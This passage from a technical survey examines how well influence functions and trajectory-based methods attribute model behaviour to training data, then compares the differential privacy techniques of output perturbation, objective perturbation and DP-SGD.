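There are infinitely many solutions, including (−0.05, −0.05) and (0.9, −1), and to first order they all change the product ab by −0.1. The exact change is −0.101, as it was for the mean, because the network's prediction is the mean of the targets. So influence is well defined for the prediction but not for the parameters.

The usual remedy is damping, which makes the formula give a single shift of −0.1/(2 + λ) in each parameter. As λ shrinks to zero, the shift approaches (−0.05, −0.05), the shortest of the possible shifts. Gradient flow from the original starting point would also move the endpoint in this direction, because gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant.

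Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a more general result for stochastic gradient descent. They assume, among other things, that the run converges quickly enough to a set of local minima and that the example's gradient has no component along the flat directions. The sensitivity of the final weights to the example then approaches the shortest solution plus a shift along the flat directions. The shift depends on the history of the run, and the influence formula leaves it out.

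Larger damping changes the answer itself. With λ = 1, the predicted change in ab is −0.067 at (1, 1) and −0.099 at (10, 0.1). Both parameter settings give the same predictions for every input, and retraining to convergence changes both by −0.101. The damped formula gives different answers because it is the first-order solution of a different problem:

minimise F(w) − tℓ(w; z) + (λ/2)‖w − w*‖²

The extra term penalises distance from the trained weights, and the weights must move farther from (1, 1) than from (10, 0.1) to produce the same change in the function.

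### Comparisons with retraining

Koh and Liang first tested the formula where its premises hold. They trained a logistic regression with an L2 penalty and 7,840 parameters on 55,000 handwritten digits and chose a test image that the model misclassified. They then took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on that test image and retrained the model once without each of them. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

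For a harder test, Koh and Liang used a convolutional network, a standard type of image classifier. They kept it to 2,616 parameters so that they could retrain it many times. They trained it on a tenth of the MNIST digits for 500,000 steps. It had not converged, and its Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86.

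This experiment shows only that the formula can rank the strongest examples in a small network near one minimum. It does not test retraining from scratch. Each retraining run started from the trained weights and lasted 30,000 steps, so it probably stayed in the region where the formula applies. Correlation is also unaffected by any change that all the runs share. Koh and Liang show that, at an unconverged point, a Newton step combines the influence of the removed example with a term −H⁻¹∇F that is nearly the same whichever example is removed. This term can make every individual prediction wrong without lowering the correlation.

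Basu, Pope and Feizi tested larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). They used datasets ranging from Iris (flower measurements) to ImageNet (photographs), and architectures ranging from the small LeNet to the 50-layer ResNet-50. Influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks, often wrong for very deep and wide ones, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. Accuracy also depended strongly on weight decay, the method for approximating the inverse Hessian, and the choice of test example.

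Later papers questioned whether these failures came from the formula or from how it was tested. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, returned to models that satisfy the convexity assumptions and then examined the metrics and procedures used for validation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of trained models, so differences between individual runs mostly reflect random variation in training.

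Suppose removing some training data raises the average test loss by 0.001, while the random seed gives the loss a standard deviation of 0.1. With 20,000 independent runs with the data and 20,000 without it, the standard error of the difference is still 0.001, as large as the effect. A low correlation between the formula's predictions and single retraining runs therefore shows that the formula cannot predict the result of a particular run, but it could still be right about the average effect.

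### The proximal Bregman response function

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) gave the most detailed reply. They identified a quantity that the damped formula approximates in a network and named it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

Let wˢ be the trained weights, which need not be a minimum of anything. Write f(w; x) for the network's output and L(u, y) for the loss of output u on target y, and assume that L is convex in u. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, both satisfy this assumption even when the network is far from convex in its weights. The Bregman divergence measures how far the loss at a new output u lies above its tangent at the old output uˢ:

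Dᵢ(u, uˢ) = L(u, yᵢ) − L(uˢ, yᵢ) − ∇L(uˢ, yᵢ)ᵀ(u − uˢ)

For an example z = (x, y), the PBRF is the w that minimises

(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(f(w; xᵢ), f(wˢ; xᵢ)) − t·L(f(w; x), y) + (λ/2)‖w − wˢ‖²

with t = 1/n for a full removal. The first term penalises changes in the network's predictions on the training data, the second rewards a higher loss on z, and the third penalises movement of the weights. For squared error, Dᵢ is the squared distance between the new and old outputs. For cross-entropy, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The true labels cancel out of Dᵢ in both cases, so the other examples affect the answer only through what the network already predicts for them.

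This objective restores the premises that the network violated. At t = 0 no term can be negative and all of them are zero at wˢ, so wˢ is a stationary point even if training stopped early. The penalty on the weights is positive everywhere else, so wˢ is also the unique global minimum. The Hessian at wˢ is G + λI, where

G = (1/n) Σ JᵢᵀHᵢJᵢ

Here Jᵢ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, and Hᵢ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the output. G is called the Gauss–Newton matrix. It has no negative eigenvalues, so adding λI makes it invertible. The second derivatives of the network itself drop out because Dᵢ has zero slope at the old output. Repeating the derivation at the start of this section then gives

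w(1/n) ≈ wˢ + (1/n)(G + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ(wˢ; z)

Practitioners had already been using this formula to approximate ordinary influence. *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that it is the exact influence for a different object.

The two-parameter network illustrates the difference. Suppose its training stops at a = b = ½, where it predicts 0.25 for x = 1. The table gives several calculations of how removing the example with target 11 changes this prediction, with λ close to zero.

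| Calculation | Change in the prediction |
|---|---|
| Train to convergence on all 100 examples | +0.750 |
| Train to convergence without the example | +0.649 |
| Difference between these two | −0.101 |
| PBRF | −0.1086 |
| Formula with the Gauss–Newton matrix | −0.1075 |
| Formula with the ordinary Hessian | +0.215 |

The ordinary Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at this point, and the formula wrongly predicts that removing the example with the highest target will raise the prediction. Continuing to train without the example also raises the prediction, but only because training had not finished. The PBRF separates the effect of the example from the effect of further training.

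### Five gaps

Bae and colleagues divided the difference between influence estimates and retraining into five steps to find out why the two disagree. For each network, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured how much each step changed the network's outputs on the training data. When they retrained from scratch, they used the original starting weights and, for the length of the original run, the same data order.

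| Gap | What changes at this step | Logistic regression | ResNet-20 on digits | Small transformer on text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start | training continues from the trained weights instead of starting again | 0.000 | 4.433 | 57.926 |
| Proximity | a penalty on distance from the trained weights is present | 0.000 | 4.061 | 30.756 |
| Non-convergence | the divergence from old predictions replaces the training loss | 0.000 | 4.940 | 61.675 |
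| Linearisation | local approximations replace the network and its loss | 0.000 | 0.001 | 5.002 |
| Solver | an approximate algorithm replaces the exact matrix inverse | 0.000 | 0.002 | 3.316 |

Logistic regression has no measurable gap at any step. In the networks, nearly all of the disagreement comes from the first three gaps, which separate retraining from the PBRF. The last two, which separate the PBRF from the computed estimate, make up only about 5% of the total even for the transformer.

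The correlations are better evidence than the small distances of how well the formula predicts the PBRF. The distances could be small just because removing one example under two penalties hardly moves the network. Across five digit classifiers, the estimated changes in test loss had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with the PBRF, compared with −0.28 to 0.51 for retraining that continued from the trained weights and −0.55 to 0.45 for retraining from scratch.

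With 20 deletions per network, correlations between unrelated numbers would have a standard deviation of about 0.23, so the individual correlations with retraining mean little. For one network and dataset, the paper gives −0.55 in one table and −0.10 in another. The agreement with the PBRF is much too strong to be chance, although the rank correlation for LeNet was only 0.52.

Bae and colleagues also varied the training conditions. Stronger weight decay reduced every gap, consistent with the fragility experiments. Contrary to those experiments, depth had no clear effect. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but increased the proximity gap, so it brought the estimate closer to the PBRF while moving the PBRF further from retraining. Removing a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearisation error.

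### A rescue or a change of subject

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are not necessarily fragile. In their account, the functions accurately estimate how a trained network would change if it were pushed to do worse on one example while its other predictions and its weights stayed close to their present values, rather than what network would result from retraining without that example.

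Part of the gap between these questions is the effect of further training, which the PBRF is right to remove. Bae and colleagues also removed it another way, by continuing training twice, once with the example and once without, and taking the difference. On four datasets, the correlation with influence estimates rose from 0.05–0.44 to 0.52–0.92. But both runs started from the trained weights, so the comparison does not reduce the warm-start gap.

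The warm-start and proximity gaps are harder to dismiss. The result of retraining depends partly on which minimum a new run would reach, and the PBRF excludes this by definition. The damping λ also helps define the question being answered, yet practitioners usually choose it to make the calculation stable. In the two-parameter network, changing λ changed the answer, and so did using a different but equivalent set of weights. Close agreement between the formula and the PBRF cannot show whether the PBRF is the right target, because Bae and colleagues constructed the PBRF so that the formula would be its first-order approximation.

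So in a network, the influence formula is better understood as an estimate of the PBRF than of the effect of retraining. How much this difference matters depends on the use. In a test on digits with 10% of the labels randomised, Bae and colleagues ranked the training images by how much removing each one was estimated to change the loss on that same image. Checking the top 20% by PBRF score found more than 80% of the wrong labels, and the influence formula also did much better than checking at random. Someone cleaning a dataset needs only a shortlist like this, because they can look at each image to confirm whether its label is wrong.

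Heo, Yun and colleagues adapted the PBRF to graph neural networks, where it estimates the effect of adding or deleting a connection in the graph (*Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*, 2025). The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents the PBRF as a way to avoid the original formula's unrealistic assumptions.

Other uses depend on what retraining would produce. The claim that a model would not have made a prediction without one person's record is about a model trained without that record, and so is a deletion certificate under the retraining standard. A high influence score in a deep network establishes neither. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that the standard repairs to the Hessian make influence functions estimate something other than the leave-one-out effect users assume they are measuring.

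In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues applied the damped Gauss–Newton formula to language models with up to 52 billion parameters and interpreted the results as approximations to the PBRF. A high score for a document means that the trained model is locally sensitive to it. Whether a model trained without that document would behave differently is a separate empirical question.

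## Attributing behaviour to training data without assuming an optimum

Each update in gradient descent has a derivative, whether or not training ends at a minimum. Researchers can therefore differentiate through the whole training run to find how the final model would change if one example were weighted slightly less at every step. The result depends on the starting weights, the order of the data and the length of training, none of which appear in the influence formula. Other researchers study how removing an example changes the distribution of models that random training produces, rather than a single trained model.

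### Differentiating through the steps

Suppose stochastic gradient descent uses batches of B examples and step size η. Lower the weight of example z from 1 to 1 − s throughout the run, and let rₖ be the rate at which the parameters wₖ at step k change with s. Differentiating the update at s = 0 gives

rₖ₊₁ = (I − ηHₖ)rₖ + (η/B)∇ℓ(wₖ; z)

where Hₖ is the Hessian of the batch loss. The last term appears only at steps whose batch contains z. The recursion starts from r₀ = 0, and w_T + r_T estimates where the same run would have ended without z. The factor I − ηHₖ also appeared in the stability bounds, where it limited how far two runs could drift apart in the worst case. Here it carries one particular change along one particular run. Nothing in the derivation requires a minimum or an invertible Hessian.

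In the earlier example of 100 numbers with mean 0, one of them 10, suppose training takes 100 full gradient steps of size 0.01 from w = 0. The influence formula predicts that removing the 10 shifts the result by −0.100. The recursion gives −0.0634, and repeating the run without the 10 gives −0.0637. Both shifts are smaller than the formula predicts because 100 steps cover only about 63% of the distance to the new minimum.

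If the gradient g and the curvature h in some direction stay roughly constant, the recursion adds up to

r_T ≈ (g/n)·(1 − e^(−ηTh))/h

In a strongly curved direction this is g/(nh), as in the influence formula. In a flat direction it approaches ηTg/n, whereas the influence formula divides by zero. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that damping of strength λ = 1/(ηT) has a similar effect. Damping is then more than a numerical convenience, since a shorter run corresponds to a larger λ. The match is rough. In the example, λ is 1 and the damped formula gives −0.05.

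The recursion follows one training example forwards and gives its effect on every prediction. Applying the chain rule backwards from one prediction gives the effect of every training example on that prediction, which is usually more useful. But the backward calculation needs the parameters from every step, and storing them all is rarely practical. As far as Bae and colleagues knew, the largest network anyone had applied exact differentiation to by 2024 had 300,000 parameters.

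### SOURCE

Their method, SOURCE, needs only a few saved checkpoints. It divides the run into segments and treats the gradient and Hessian within each segment as varying randomly around fixed averages g and H. A segment of K steps then multiplies any change inherited from earlier segments by e^(−ηKH) and adds

(1/n)(I − e^(−ηKH))H⁻¹g

When a model's weights change early in training, later training erases the change in directions where the loss is strongly curved and preserves it in directions where the loss is flat. SOURCE accounts for this, so it can estimate how data from an early training stage affects a model that later trained on something else. Influence functions treat the data from both stages as one dataset and assume that the final weights are optimal for it.

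The standard test of such estimates is the linear datamodelling score (LDS). The researcher removes many random subsets of the training data, retrains the model each time, and records the loss or another measurement on a chosen query. The method predicts the effect of each removal by adding up its attribution scores for the removed examples. The LDS is the rank correlation between predictions and results, averaged over queries. A score of 1 means the predicted order always matches the actual order, and 0 means no correlation on average. Because the LDS compares only rankings, it does not penalise a method that overestimates every effect tenfold.

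Bae and colleagues compared several methods on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. They removed half the data each time and averaged the retrained models' results over random seeds.

| Method | How it works | LDS, one model | LDS, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | compresses gradients at the end of training by random projection | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Hydra | differentiates through the run but sets every Hessian to zero | 0.16 | 0.17 |
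| TracIn | adds up products of gradients at saved checkpoints | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions | use EK-FAC, a compact layer-by-layer approximation of the Gauss–Newton matrix | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | uses six checkpoints in three segments, with EK-FAC | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Hydra's low score suggests that following the training run helps little without accounting for curvature. SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC because it repeats their main calculations at each checkpoint. A version that averages the parameters within each segment takes about three times as much and scored 0.42 with one model.

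SOURCE's advantage was clearest when training stopped early. On networks trained for only three epochs with 30% of the labels or targets corrupted, influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. With ten models on CIFAR-10, however, another method scored higher than SOURCE. Bae and colleagues also warn that the Hessian may change too drastically during the pre-training of large transformers for a few segments to describe it.

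The earlier low scores of influence functions were due partly to numerical problems, not only to non-convexity. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solver and ran it for hundreds of steps. This raised the LDS of ordinary influence functions to about 0.5 in many settings. Averaging over several models often raised it to 0.6, including for a convolutional network on which EK-FAC alone scored 0.25.

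### MAGIC

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compute the derivative exactly for one fixed run. They argue that no method can predict the random variation between runs from the training data, so they keep the initial parameters and data order the same when they retrain. The final model is then a deterministic function of the weights on the training examples.

For plain stochastic gradient descent, the backward calculation starts from the gradient of the query's loss at the final weights, Δ_T, and repeats

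Δₖ = (I − ηHₖ)Δₖ₊₁

Each time z appears in a batch, it contributes (η/B)∇ℓ(wₖ; z)ᵀΔₖ₊₁ to the predicted change in the query's loss. One backward pass gives the sum of these contributions for each training example. The REPLAY algorithm, from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), makes this pass practical by storing only about log T of the T intermediate states and recomputing the rest.

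With a random 1% of the data removed, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 for a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. It reached 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on instructions, while earlier methods did no better than chance. These scores are not comparable with SOURCE's, because Bae and colleagues removed half the data and averaged over seeds. The fixed-seed test also disadvantages the earlier methods, because they aim to predict the average over runs.

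A September 2026 follow-up, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), reports somewhat lower scores for images, with 0.91 on CIFAR-10 when 1% is removed and 0.78 when 5% is removed. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from short stories, the score was above 0.99 in both cases. Fine-tuning starts from a fixed pre-trained model, so its response to changes in the data may be closer to linear than that of training from scratch.

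Only the derivative is exact. Using it to predict the effect of removing an example is still a linear approximation, with no bound on the error. For the earlier loss with minima near −1 and 1, changing one of the n examples in a run that starts at 0 moves the endpoint by about 2, from one minimum to the other, while the derivative of a long run predicts a shift of only about 1/n.

Ilyas and Engstrom therefore require training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the examples' weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, and adapting one can take work. A simple remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the fixed starting point. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that networks are most sensitive to disturbance at the very start of training. However, the derivative then leaves out the data's influence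 during those first steps.

The method is also limited by computation, since each query takes 3–5 times as much as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one processor for the CIFAR-10 network. Chen and colleagues' method, SPELL, reduces this by starting a backward pass from a weighted sum of many queries' gradients, which returns the same weighted sum of their influence scores. With 50 backward passes for 500 queries, SPELL had an LDS of 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on the stories. With 100 passes it reached 0.45 and 0.55, still far below the scores from one pass per query.

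### The distribution of trained models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues compare the distributions of a measurement with and without a training example. They can compare the means, the variances, or the whole distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. To estimate the difference, they train several models, differentiate through each run, and shift each model by its derivative. The shifted models stand in for a sample of models trained without the example.

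The choice of measure can change which example counts as most influential. In a small regression problem, removing one point shifted the average prediction most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. The LDS would not capture the second effect because it compares only averages.

As described in the previous section, Mlodozeniec and colleagues proved that the derivative of a long run approaches the shortest solution of the influence equation plus a shift along the flat directions. Besides the conditions given there, the theorem assumes that step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, parameters stay bounded, and positive curvatures stay bounded away from zero. If the run approaches a saddle point instead of a minimum, they expect the derivative to diverge. In a network trained to predict the strength of concrete, the correlation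 between the two estimates rose to about 90% late in training, and the flat directions had almost no effect on predictions.

The theorem compares two derivatives, and both can miss the effect of retraining even on average. This happens with the earlier two-minimum loss when the starting point is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Changing one training example moves each minimum by about 1/n. It also sends a fraction 1/n of the runs to the other minimum, about 2 away, so the mean endpoint moves by about 3/n. For almost every starting point, the derivative of a long run accounts only for the first 1/n. The remaining 2/n comes from a tiny range of starting points near the ridge, where the derivative is very large, and a practical sample of runs will probably contain none of them. It is unclear how much this matters in real networks. In the concrete experiment, the shifted models were closer to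 the retrained ones than the original models were.

A Bayesian version replaces the training algorithm by the kind of long-run distribution that Langevin unlearning uses, with density proportional to exp(−βF(w)). If each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an example, then β = n yields the Bayesian posterior under a uniform prior. Subtracting tℓ(w; z) from F, as in the influence derivation, changes the average of any measurement φ at the rate

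d/dt E[φ(w)] = β·Cov(φ(w), ℓ(w; z))

This covariance requires neither a minimum nor a Hessian. A researcher can sample many parameter settings and check whether the query's loss and the example's loss rise and fall together. For the mean of 100 numbers, the covariance formula gives −0.1, the same as the influence formula. When there are several minima, it also accounts for probability shifting between them.

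As in Langevin unlearning, the difficulty is sampling from all the minima. Ordinary training does not sample from this distribution either, although its randomness makes it similar to methods that do. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that as β grows, shifting each sampled model by the influence formula becomes the best small, smooth correction for removing an example, up to higher-order terms. But they assume the removed example has the same loss at every global minimum, which excludes the two-minima case.

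### Evidence from language models

Most work on language models uses approximations that need less computation and are applied at the end of training, such as EK-FAC. Another, TrackStar, compresses the gradients and rescales them using their correlations. Sindlinger and colleagues summarise discouraging earlier results, including Chang and colleagues' finding that TrackStar was worse than BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, at retrieving texts that state a fact. When Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-scoring documents in only 30–55% of cases.

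Neither result shows where the model learned the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this more directly by training GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with and without the sentences that carried one of four grammatical patterns or a fact linking two entities, such as a country and its capital. They kept only the test questions that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. Each question paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and they ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one.

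The table gives the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that carried the property, for the models trained on the most text.

| Property | Example | Best influence method | Share with the property | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars | K-FAC | up to 86% | lower |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? | K-FAC | up to 51% | about the same |
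| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore | K-FAC | up to 51% | lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself | K-FAC | up to 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | a country's capital | TrackStar | up to 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | a country's capital | TrackStar | up to 26% | lower |

K-FAC is a simpler form of EK-FAC. Comparing gradients without correcting for curvature was consistently the weakest method. Keyword search did badly on facts partly because the statements were paired. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so the search just looked for mentions of France. It did much better when it ranked sentences by the correct statement alone. But for reflexive pronouns and words that need a negation, the influence methods worked poorly without the incorrect sentence, which a developer investigating a real output may not have.

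A low share does not prove that the influence scores are wrong, because many of the other high-scoring sentences were related to the property. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn to use "himself". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten under K-FAC mentioned only one of the two entities, and 19% mentioned both. A high share does not prove that the scores are right either, since keyword search found every reflexive pronoun without using the model. The filtering shows that the removed sentences mattered as a group, but Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without the individual sentences that scored highest, and they used only one random seed.

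Facts were hard to isolate. Filtering the general corpus lowered accuracy on the supported facts by only 3.7 percentage points, leaving 52 facts for the test. Filtering Wikipedia lowered it by only 3.2 points, leaving 261.

### Certified rankings

In 2025, Li and colleagues reported what they called the first non-vacuous certified bounds for attribution in neural networks. On CIFAR-10, they certified 68.7% of comparisons between influence scores. The certificates guarantee that the ranking stays the same when the training distribution shifts slightly, but not that it matches the effect of retraining.

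They start from a form of the TRAK score,

φ(z_test)ᵀQ⁻¹φ(z)

where φ is a vector of gradients at the trained parameters and Q is the average of φφᵀ over the training data, plus a little damping. They place an interval of ±εL around each score. Here ε is the allowed shift in the data, measured by Wasserstein distance, and L bounds how fast the score can change. Two scores have a certified order if their intervals do not overlap.

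With ordinary distances between feature vectors, L was about 77 million and no comparison was certified. Li and colleagues then measured distance relative to the spread of the data in each direction, which reduced L to about 1.01 million. This also changed the meaning of ε: in a direction where the features have a standard deviation of 0.01, a shift of 0.01 now counts as a distance of 1. The two certificates therefore cover different sets of changes, and the 76-fold reduction in L does not by itself make the scores 76 times more stable. The share of certified comparisons also depends on ε, but the text reports the 68.7% without giving the value of ε. At ε = 0.001 with this L, two scores would have to differ by more than about 2,000 for their comparison to be certified.

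The intervals use a first-order approximation and leave out an error of order ε² without bounding it. The algorithm also caps one of the factors in L for unusual test images, which can make the intervals for those images narrower than the theorem requires.

The largest restriction is that Li and colleagues trained only the last linear layer, with 5,130 parameters, of an 18-layer network already trained on ImageNet. That problem is convex under a standard classification loss, so the experiment avoids the jumps between minima that they identify as the obstacle in deep networks. Any error in TRAK also carries over to the certificate, and TRAK's LDS was 0.08 with a single model in the FashionMNIST comparison.

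## Differential privacy: noise on the final model or noise on every step

Attribution estimates how much one record changed a trained model, whereas differential privacy limits that change in advance for every record. It requires that training on any two neighbouring datasets D and D′, which differ in one record, produce (ε, δ)-indistinguishable distributions of models. Some papers define neighbours by replacing a record and others by adding or removing one. Replacing a record is a removal plus an addition, so it can double the distance that the noise has to hide.

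The guarantee holds for every pair of datasets that differ in one record, even if the observer knows all the other records. Later processing of the model cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the data again. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an observer who thought it 50% likely that a person's record was in the data can be at most 73% sure of it after seeing the model.

A company can add noise once, to the trained model or to the training problem, or at every training step. Only the proofs for adding noise once rely on a unique minimiser.

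### Noise on the minimiser

*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2011) studies linear classifiers with an L2 penalty of strength λ. It assumes feature vectors of length at most 1 and a convex loss with slope at most 1, such as the logistic loss. Its simpler method, output perturbation, finds the minimiser w* of the penalised loss and releases w* + b, where the random vector b has density proportional to exp(−nλε‖b‖/2).

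To see why this is private, take any released model y. It requires the noise y − w* if the dataset was D, and y − w′* if it was D′. The lengths of these two vectors differ by at most ‖w* − w′*‖, which the stability bound limits to 2/(λn). The two probability densities at y therefore differ by a factor of at most

exp((nλε/2)·(2/(λn))) = e^ε

and δ is zero. The noise has an average length of 2d/(nλε), which is 2 for n = 10,000, λ = 0.01, ε = 1 and d = 100. Gaussian noise for the same model had a length of about 1, but it needed a δ of 10⁻⁵.

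The proof bounds the distance between the minimisers w* and w′* by setting the gradient to zero at both. It also requires each dataset to have only one minimiser. For the earlier loss with minima near −1 and 1, the global minimiser can move by about 2 at every sample size, so collecting more data would never reduce the noise.

### Noise in the objective

The second method of Chaudhuri and colleagues, objective perturbation, changes the problem instead of the answer. It draws b first and then releases the exact minimiser of

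F(w) + bᵀw/n

The density of b is proportional to exp(−ε′‖b‖/2), with ε′ slightly smaller than ε. Guo and colleagues later used the same kind of random linear term to hide the gradient left over after a deletion.

The gradient of the perturbed objective is zero at the released model y, so b = −n∇F(y). The data and y therefore determine the noise vector b. Each b also produces exactly one y, because a strictly convex objective has only one minimiser. Since this correspondence is one-to-one, the density of y is the density of the corresponding b multiplied by |det(n∇²F(y))|, which accounts for how the correspondence stretches or shrinks volumes.

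When one record is replaced and y stays fixed, the noise vector that produces y changes by at most 2 in length, which changes its density by a factor of at most e^ε′. The determinant changes by a factor of at most (1 + c/(nλ))², where c bounds the second derivative of the loss and equals ¼ for logistic regression. With n = 10,000 and λ = 0.01, this factor is 1.005, which uses up 0.005 of ε. If λ is too small for the chosen ε, the method adds a further penalty.

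Objective perturbation moves the model less in directions that the data determine well, whereas output perturbation adds equal noise in every direction. A small b shifts the minimiser by about H⁻¹b/n, where H is the Hessian of F. If the penalty contributes curvature of 0.01 in some direction and the data raise the total to 0.1, the shift is a tenth of what it would be without the data. In experiments by Chaudhuri and colleagues, objective perturbation generally gave more accurate classifiers than output perturbation.

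For a network, the proof fails at two points. First, b no longer determines the model if the objective has several minimisers, as also happens in the deletion proof of Guo and colleagues. Second, the Hessian can have a zero eigenvalue on one dataset but not on its neighbour, in which case the ratio of the determinants has no upper bound.

A random quadratic term can supply the missing curvature in some problems. In *Quadratic Objective Perturbation*, Cortild and Cartis (2026) add a random positive quadratic form along with the linear term, which makes a convex objective strongly convex. They replace the bound on the gradients everywhere with a bound on how much the records' gradients differ at one publicly known point. But they still assume that each record's loss is convex. In a network, the random curvature would have to outweigh the most negative curvature of the loss, just as an L2 penalty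 would.

### When the solver stops early

*Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates* (2019) points out that the standard guarantee for objective perturbation holds only for the exact minimiser. Real solvers only approximate it, and even a tiny error can reveal a record if the error depends on the data, for example if the seventh decimal digit of one weight is even when the record is present and odd otherwise.

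Stopping early only adds to the distance that the noise must hide, so output perturbation simply needs more noise. Objective perturbation needs a second round of noise, which uses its own share of ε and δ. *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (2024) analyses a method by Iyengar and colleagues that stops once the gradient has length at most τ. Because the objective is strongly convex, the model is then within τ/λ of the exact minimiser. The solver's errors on two neighbouring datasets therefore differ by at most 2τ/λ, and Gaussian noise hides this difference. With τ = 10⁻⁶ and λ = 0.01, the bound is 0.0002. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the extra noise has a standard deviation of about 0.001 per coordinate, a hundredth of what hiding the movement of the minimiser itself would take.

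Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, avoid the second draw of noise. They draw one Gaussian vector, add it to the gradient at every step, and release the model after N steps of gradient descent from zero. They ask which noise vector makes the run end at y after N steps, rather than which one makes y a minimiser. They prove that, after enough steps, there is at most one such vector within a large ball that almost always contains the noise. The old argument about densities and determinants then applies even though the run stops before reaching the minimiser, with a correction that shrinks by a constant factor per step.

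For logistic regression with n = 10,000 and λ = 0.01, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 per coordinate gives ε = 1 with δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁶, once the correction is negligible. The number of steps required is about 2β/λ, here 52, times a logarithmic factor. The proof doesn't need the exact minimiser, but it does need strong convexity, which makes the influence of early steps fade and keeps the correspondence between noise and model one-to-one.

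### Noise on every gradient

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, considered adding noise only to the final parameters of a network. They rejected this because there is generally no useful, tight bound on how those parameters depend on the data, and noise for the worst case would destroy the model. Their algorithm, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), controls each step instead:

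1. Pick a random batch, including each example with probability q.
2. Compute each example's gradient separately and clip it to length at most C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and take a gradient step.

The number σ is called the noise multiplier. The algorithm has to clip each example's gradient before adding the gradients up. If it clipped only their average, one example could still change the direction of the whole step.

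At every step, whatever the current weights are, adding or removing one example changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most C. Noise added to the sum hides that change, and the rest of the step uses only the noisy sum. The proof therefore doesn't require the loss to be convex or smooth, or training to reach a minimum, and training may stop at any point fixed in advance. Koloskova and colleagues rely on the same property of clipping when they fine-tune a network with noise to delete records.

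DP-SGD also matches the best private methods for convex problems. Watkins and Arora recount that Bassily, Smith and Thakurta used noisy gradient descent in 2014 to reach the best possible excess training loss, of order √d/(nε), for convex Lipschitz losses on a bounded set. With strong convexity, the best rate improves to d/(n²ε²). For d = 100, n = 10,000 and ε = 1, these are 0.001 and 0.000001, ignoring constants. Strong convexity can greatly reduce the excess loss due to privacy, but DP-SGD is private without it.

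### Adding up the steps

Each noisy step reveals a little about a record, and these small amounts add up. The sum is easiest to calculate when every step uses the full dataset, so that q = 1. In the worst case, a record pushes every gradient sum by the full length C in the same direction. Measured in units of C, an observer who sees all the steps then has T readings with standard deviation σ, whose mean is 1 if the record is present and 0 if it is absent. The average of the readings has a standard deviation of σ/√T. Telling the two cases apart is therefore exactly as hard as telling apart two normal distributions with unit variance whose means differ by

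μ = √T/σ

With a noise multiplier of 50, μ is 1 after 2,500 steps and 2 after 10,000. The table shows what these values mean for an observer who wrongly reports an absent record as present 5% of the time.

| Steps | μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Share of present records the best test detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 1 | 4.4 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 10.0 | 64% |

The noise can be large compared with the gradient. With 10,000 examples and σ = 50, the noise in the average gradient has a standard deviation of 0.005C per coordinate. In a network with a million parameters, the noise vector has length about 5C, while the average clipped gradient has length at most C. Training can still make progress because the noise points in a new direction at every step and partly cancels out over many steps. With a million examples, the noise needed for the same privacy level has length only 0.05C.

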